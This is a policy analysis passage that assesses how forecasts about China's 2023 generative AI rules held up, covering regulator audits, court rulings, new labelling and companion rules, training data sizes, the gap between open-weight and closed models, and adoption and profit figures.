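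The CAC also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on specialised CAC teams that audited models for appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. The CAC reported that Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and wrote strict rules for collecting data from the web. Other companies, including 360, improved their software for blocking political and pornographic content. In these cases the CAC intervened in both training data and filters, and the result was corrections rather than fines.

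Triolo's forecast that the rules would at first be mainly a deterrent is *partly borne out*. As Triolo expected, companies had to develop their own methods of political alignment. But the main pressure came from the need for approval before launch, which was in place within weeks of the rules taking effect. A company cannot lawfully open a service of this kind without approval, so the requirement does more than deter companies through fear of later punishment.

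Meinhardt described a power to enforce privacy rules but did not predict how often the authorities would use it. The power exists, but most of it comes from the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which already let regulators order an app that misuses personal data to suspend or end its service. The claim that they could act "as soon as" they discovered a violation was also overstated, because the draft reserved suspension for serious cases and for companies that refused to make corrections. The prediction is *partly borne out*. How strictly the authorities enforce the privacy rules is *still open*. The standard gives them specific things to check, including a sample of at least 4,000 training items for personal information used without consent or another legal basis, but the CAC's filing notices do not include the results of such checks.

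Courts have dealt with harm to private parties. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a company had infringed copyright because its website, which used another provider's model, generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan, about 1,400 US dollars, and criticised it for lacking a complaint channel, warnings to users and labels on the pictures. But it refused to order the company to remove Ultraman images from the training data, because the company had not trained the model. The ruling partly answers how an app company and a model developer share responsibility, a question the Interim Measures left open.

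The Hangzhou Internet Court took a similar approach in a case reported in January 2026. A company's chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised compensation if the information was wrong. The court rejected the user's claim, holding that the promise did not bind the company and that the company would be liable only if it had been at fault. Both courts looked at whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, which fits the Interim Measures' move away from demanding accurate output.

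These outcomes lend some support to the argument in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, that China's approach is strategically lenient. In Zhang's view, the rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the state wants the industry to grow. The small award in Guangzhou and the removal of the draft's fine fit this view, but the filing system does not, at least for political content, because companies must prove that their models are acceptable before the public can use them. The evidence suggests that China controls political content strictly before launch and is more lenient afterwards about harm to individuals and copyright owners.

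### More rules, built from the same tools

Sheehan's forecast covered both new rules and the reuse of existing tools. Han Kun Law Offices' overview of China's AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), lists seven sets issued or drafted by April 2026. Four came after the Interim Measures and cover content labels, research ethics, human-like companions and digital humans (computer-generated characters such as virtual presenters).

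The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, expand on a duty in the deep synthesis rules. Providers must add a visible label and put identifying information in the file's metadata. App stores must check whether an app generates content with AI and whether it has the required labels.

The rules on human-like companions took effect in July 2026 and cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. They reuse the security assessment, so a provider must send a report to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches such a service, makes a major change to it, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The service filing also applies, and the CAC's count for September and October 2026 includes one companion service. But the rules also add duties with no close equivalent in the Interim Measures, such as contacting a guardian or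 emergency contact when a user threatens suicide.

Even the ethics rules, in force since March 2026, use the earlier procedures. They require outside experts to review certain high-risk projects, but a company can skip this review if it has already completed a filing or registration that included an ethics review.

In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China invited comments by 2 August on a revision of the general rules for internet services. According to a summary by Yicai, the draft has 94 articles and a new section on services that use AI. The section covers labels, recommendation algorithms and the response to major AI safety risks, and would bar companies from forcing users to use AI services. The draft moves towards the broader kind of regulation that Sheehan contrasted with China's approach, since it would put duties from several separate rules into one general text. But it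 would cover only internet services, and the companion rules took effect in July. Sheehan's forecast is *borne out* on both counts.

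## Predictions about Chinese developers, and how they fared

The growing number of filings shows that companies could satisfy the CAC, but not that they built good products or made money. Toner, Creemers, Haluza, Huang and Triolo made claims about this in DigiChina's forum.

### Toner's forecast about training data

Toner argued that the supply of data already limited how large and sophisticated models could become, so strict rules on data would leave Chinese developers without enough. Published training-set sizes are a direct check on this prediction. Developers measure them in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

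The Qwen3 figure below comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the DeepSeek figure comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The other three figures come from an appendix to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025).

| Model | Developer | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta (US) | About 15 trillion |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google (US) | About 12 trillion |
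| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba (China) | Up to 18 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 33 trillion |

Alibaba doubled its training set between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 while the Interim Measures were in force. It used another of its models to extract text from PDF-like documents, added synthetic data, and increased the number of languages from 29 to 119. Token counts do not measure quality, and the comparison with American developers is less complete because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish such figures for their best models.

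There are also signs of better filtering tools, the outcome Toner thought less likely. Alibaba built a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety, among other things, to help it filter and combine data. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated web pages, but it gave a technical reason, that such pages can cause model collapse, in which a model deteriorates after training on machine-made text. Every developer has reasons to filter data, so these tools are weak evidence that the rules had an effect.

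### The gap to the best closed models

Toner's forecast also covered whether Chinese developers could keep pace with foreign ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The gap runs from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on an index of benchmark tests to the day a developer released the weights of a model with the same score.

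| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days, but only because 29 more days had passed. Kimi was the best open-weight model and scored 337, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

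The 93 days are the time since the public could first use a closed model as good as Kimi on this index, not the time Moonshot would need to reach 368. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the labs themselves could be larger. But the comparison leaves out Chinese models without public weights, and one of those could be ahead of Kimi.

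The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on a different index in October 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to judge all past models on one set. They add that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If so, the practical gap has narrowed more than the drop from 130 days to 64 suggests.

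DeepSeek's own estimate is similar to Raschka's. It placed DeepSeek-V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best models on reasoning tests.

### Judging the forecast

Taken as written, Toner's forecast is *not borne out*. Chinese developers assembled very large datasets and came within months of the best public models.

This is weaker evidence about Toner's reasoning than it seems. Toner was writing about the April draft, and the CAC softened the clause on data quality and exempted research before the rules took effect. Nobody had to comply with the draft, so the record can't show how it would have affected developers. There is still less reason to mark this forecast *condition unmet* than Chen's warning, because Chen stated the condition and Toner did not, and anyone who predicts the effects of a draft takes the risk that it will change.

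The word "struggle" also makes the prediction hard to judge. A dataset of 36 trillion tokens shows that Alibaba succeeded, but not how hard that was or what the company had to leave out.

The remaining gap isn't evidence in Toner's favour either, because the rules were not the only thing holding developers back. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong, Webster and colleagues (2025) count these controls and the launch of ChatGPT as the two shocks that hit Chinese developers that year. A three-month gap could come from a shortage of chips, a later start, the data rules or all of these, and benchmark scores cannot separate these causes.

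The forecast also assumed that more capable models would need more data, which has become less true. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot attributes the change to much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The chip controls limit computing power, so by 2026 they were probably a bigger constraint on developers than the rules on training data.

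Toner returned to the subject in June 2023, a few weeks before the final rules came out, in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). The three argued that fear of China should not stop the United States from regulating AI. They wrote that China trailed its competitors in language models by "years, not months", and Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years. They now saw the data rules as one problem among several. Among the Chinese models they had studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese chips. They also thought Chinese labs relied too much on reproducing foreign research.

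The essay's description of mid-2023 was soon out of date, though later progress does not refute it. DeepSeek-R1 was only about four months behind when it came out in January 2025. The essay's more cautious claim, that China did not appear "poised to surge ahead", still fits the evidence as of December 2026.

### General chatbots and specialised services

Creemers expected political censorship and industrial policy to make Chinese services develop differently from ChatGPT. These services would be built into products such as cars, limited to particular tasks, and less "headline-grabbing" than Western ones.

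The first part of this forecast is *not borne out*. General-purpose chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek became mass products. In a December 2025 survey by the state-run China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), published in *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), 86% of generative AI users used standalone apps, 41% used assistants built into mobile devices, and 23% used features inside other mobile apps. The most common use was getting questions answered (76%). DeepSeek also made headlines. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that it "surprised the world" with its January 2025 model.

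AI features built into other apps may still catch up with technology companies' AI apps. People spent an average of 35 minutes a month on the built-in features, up 70% from a year earlier, compared with 143 minutes on the technology companies' apps.

Triolo warned about heavy guardrails and dull answers. The verdict is *condition unmet* on most subjects, because the national standard limits unnecessary refusals and most everyday requests have nothing to do with politics. The refusals Pan and Xu measured show that the guardrails are heavy on Chinese politics.

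User numbers in China are poor evidence on this point, since ChatGPT is not officially available there. Foreign developers have a freer choice. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were based on Chinese ones, The Decoder reported. The top six models on one global usage ranking were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Low prices explain part of this demand, but the guardrails evidently did not deter these users.

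### Industry, public services and business software

The second part of Creemers's forecast, on state-backed uses in industry and public services, has been more accurate. CNNIC cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that the share of Chinese industrial companies using large models or AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The 2025 figure is probably too high for industry as a whole. In October 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, put the share of larger manufacturers using any AI technology at just over 30%, though this should be higher than the share using only large models or agents. The two figures probably come from different samples, and the lower one is safer to use.

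Creemers also thought AI could help in places short of doctors and teachers. In 2025 the National Health Commission and four other agencies set a goal of widespread AI assistance in local clinics by 2027. Ant Group's health app has more than 30 million monthly users, and Shenzhen uses AI for tasks such as handling official documents and routing residents' complaints. These examples show that the state supports AI and that people use it, but they don't show that care or teaching has improved in poor rural areas. Overall, Creemers's forecast is *partly borne out*.

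Haluza's forecast about software sold as an online service started from a gap in the market, as Chinese companies had moved their computing to the cloud but were slower to move business processes such as administration. Xinhua's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026) reports that use of AI office tools has since more than doubled in a year. China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) reports that 254,000 small and medium-sized companies developing AI software were founded in the first quarter of 2025.

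This is evidence of demand for AI at work and of many companies hoping to supply it. It is weaker evidence of a growing market for rented software, because a company can instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. Strong Chinese open-weight models may even have reduced the market Haluza had in mind.

Haluza also suggested that developers could aim for politically safe areas. Of the AI investment CNNIC counted in 2025, 38% went to robotics and 15% to applications in traditional industries, both of which are politically safe. But robots attract investors for many other reasons, and the success of general chatbots shows that companies did not have to limit themselves to safe subjects. Haluza's forecast is *partly borne out*, mainly on the spread of AI at work.

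### Users, productivity and profit

Huang wrote that it was unclear whether Chinese tools could match the "productive potential, profitability, and consumer excitement" seen elsewhere. The answer differs among these three measures.

The answer to the question about consumers is yes. CNNIC counted 602 million users in December 2025, up from about 249 million a year earlier. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported that the total had passed 700 million, more than half the population, by the end of June 2026. The technology is popular, but the average user does not depend on it. CNNIC counts anyone who used generative AI in the previous six months, and 143 minutes a month is less than five minutes a day.

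It is still unclear whether AI has raised productivity. A third of users make work summaries, meeting notes or presentations with AI, and 11% use it to write code. China Daily describes an energy company that used AI inspection to cut defects on a battery line from 0.3% to 0.05%. One factory's success does not show the effect on the whole economy, and adoption figures show only that companies are trying the technology.

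Whether developers can make a profit is *still open* as well, and the contributors who returned to the subject were doubtful. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, wrote that the boom after DeepSeek's breakthrough had raised questions about whether China's AI strategy was economically viable. Similarly, Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that several ways for companies to earn money from releasing open-weight models were emerging, but that the long-term viability of these approaches was uncertain.

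Moonshot, for example, charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and customers with enough computing power can run Moonshot's model themselves. Investors have remained willing to wait. CNNIC counted 1,534 AI investment deals in 2025 worth about 153 billion yuan (roughly US$22 billion), two-thirds more than in 2024.

### What the rules cost companies

Chinese models succeeded, but compliance still burdened their developers, most clearly by delaying them. About five months passed between Baidu's presentation of Ernie Bot and the first approvals. The regulator did not cause all of that delay, since Toner, Xiao and Ding report that early users found Ernie Bot weak at basic maths and translation.

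Companies also had to pay for testing and staff. Huang noted in April 2023 that the security company QiAnXin was already looking into selling compliance services to AI developers, which suggests it expected the work to be substantial. The national standard sets the same minimum of manual data checks for companies of all sizes, so a start-up that trains its own model bears a larger expense relative to its budget than Alibaba, for which the expense is minor.

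In their essay, Toner, Xiao and Ding make the strongest case that political control also damaged the products. Developers did not understand their models well enough to block only the forbidden subjects, so they had to choose between useful answers and safe ones, and the penalties for a mistake pushed Chinese companies towards safe ones. One chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine might recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Some users of XiaoIce, a popular chatbot, thought it had become less capable, possibly because of added guardrails. The essay also reports that start-ups were moving abroad, partly to escape Chinese regulation but also to reach foreign investors and avoid American restrictions.

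Most of this evidence is anecdotal, predates the final rules, and concerns censorship in general more than the Interim Measures. It makes some slowdown likely, especially in 2023, and Chinese developers might have caught up sooner without the rules. But the later record makes it unlikely that regulation was a decisive obstacle.

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy swings between control and growth depending on how strong China's leaders think the country is in technology and the economy. They describe a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, followed by a "Catch-Up Era" until early 2025, in which the government loosened restrictions to help growth. The April 2023 draft appeared during the Catch-Up Era, so it looks more like an exception than the start of a new crackdown. Anyone who expected the rules to leave China far behind also had to assume that the government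 would let this happen.

The same account implies that success could bring tighter control. Observers have speculated since January 2025 that the government would eventually restrict open-weight models, which anyone can use for cyberattacks or other harm. Meinhardt and colleagues found that government support played a substantial part in these models' success, and warned that the support might not continue. Webster wrote that, as of August 2026, the open releases had "kept coming".
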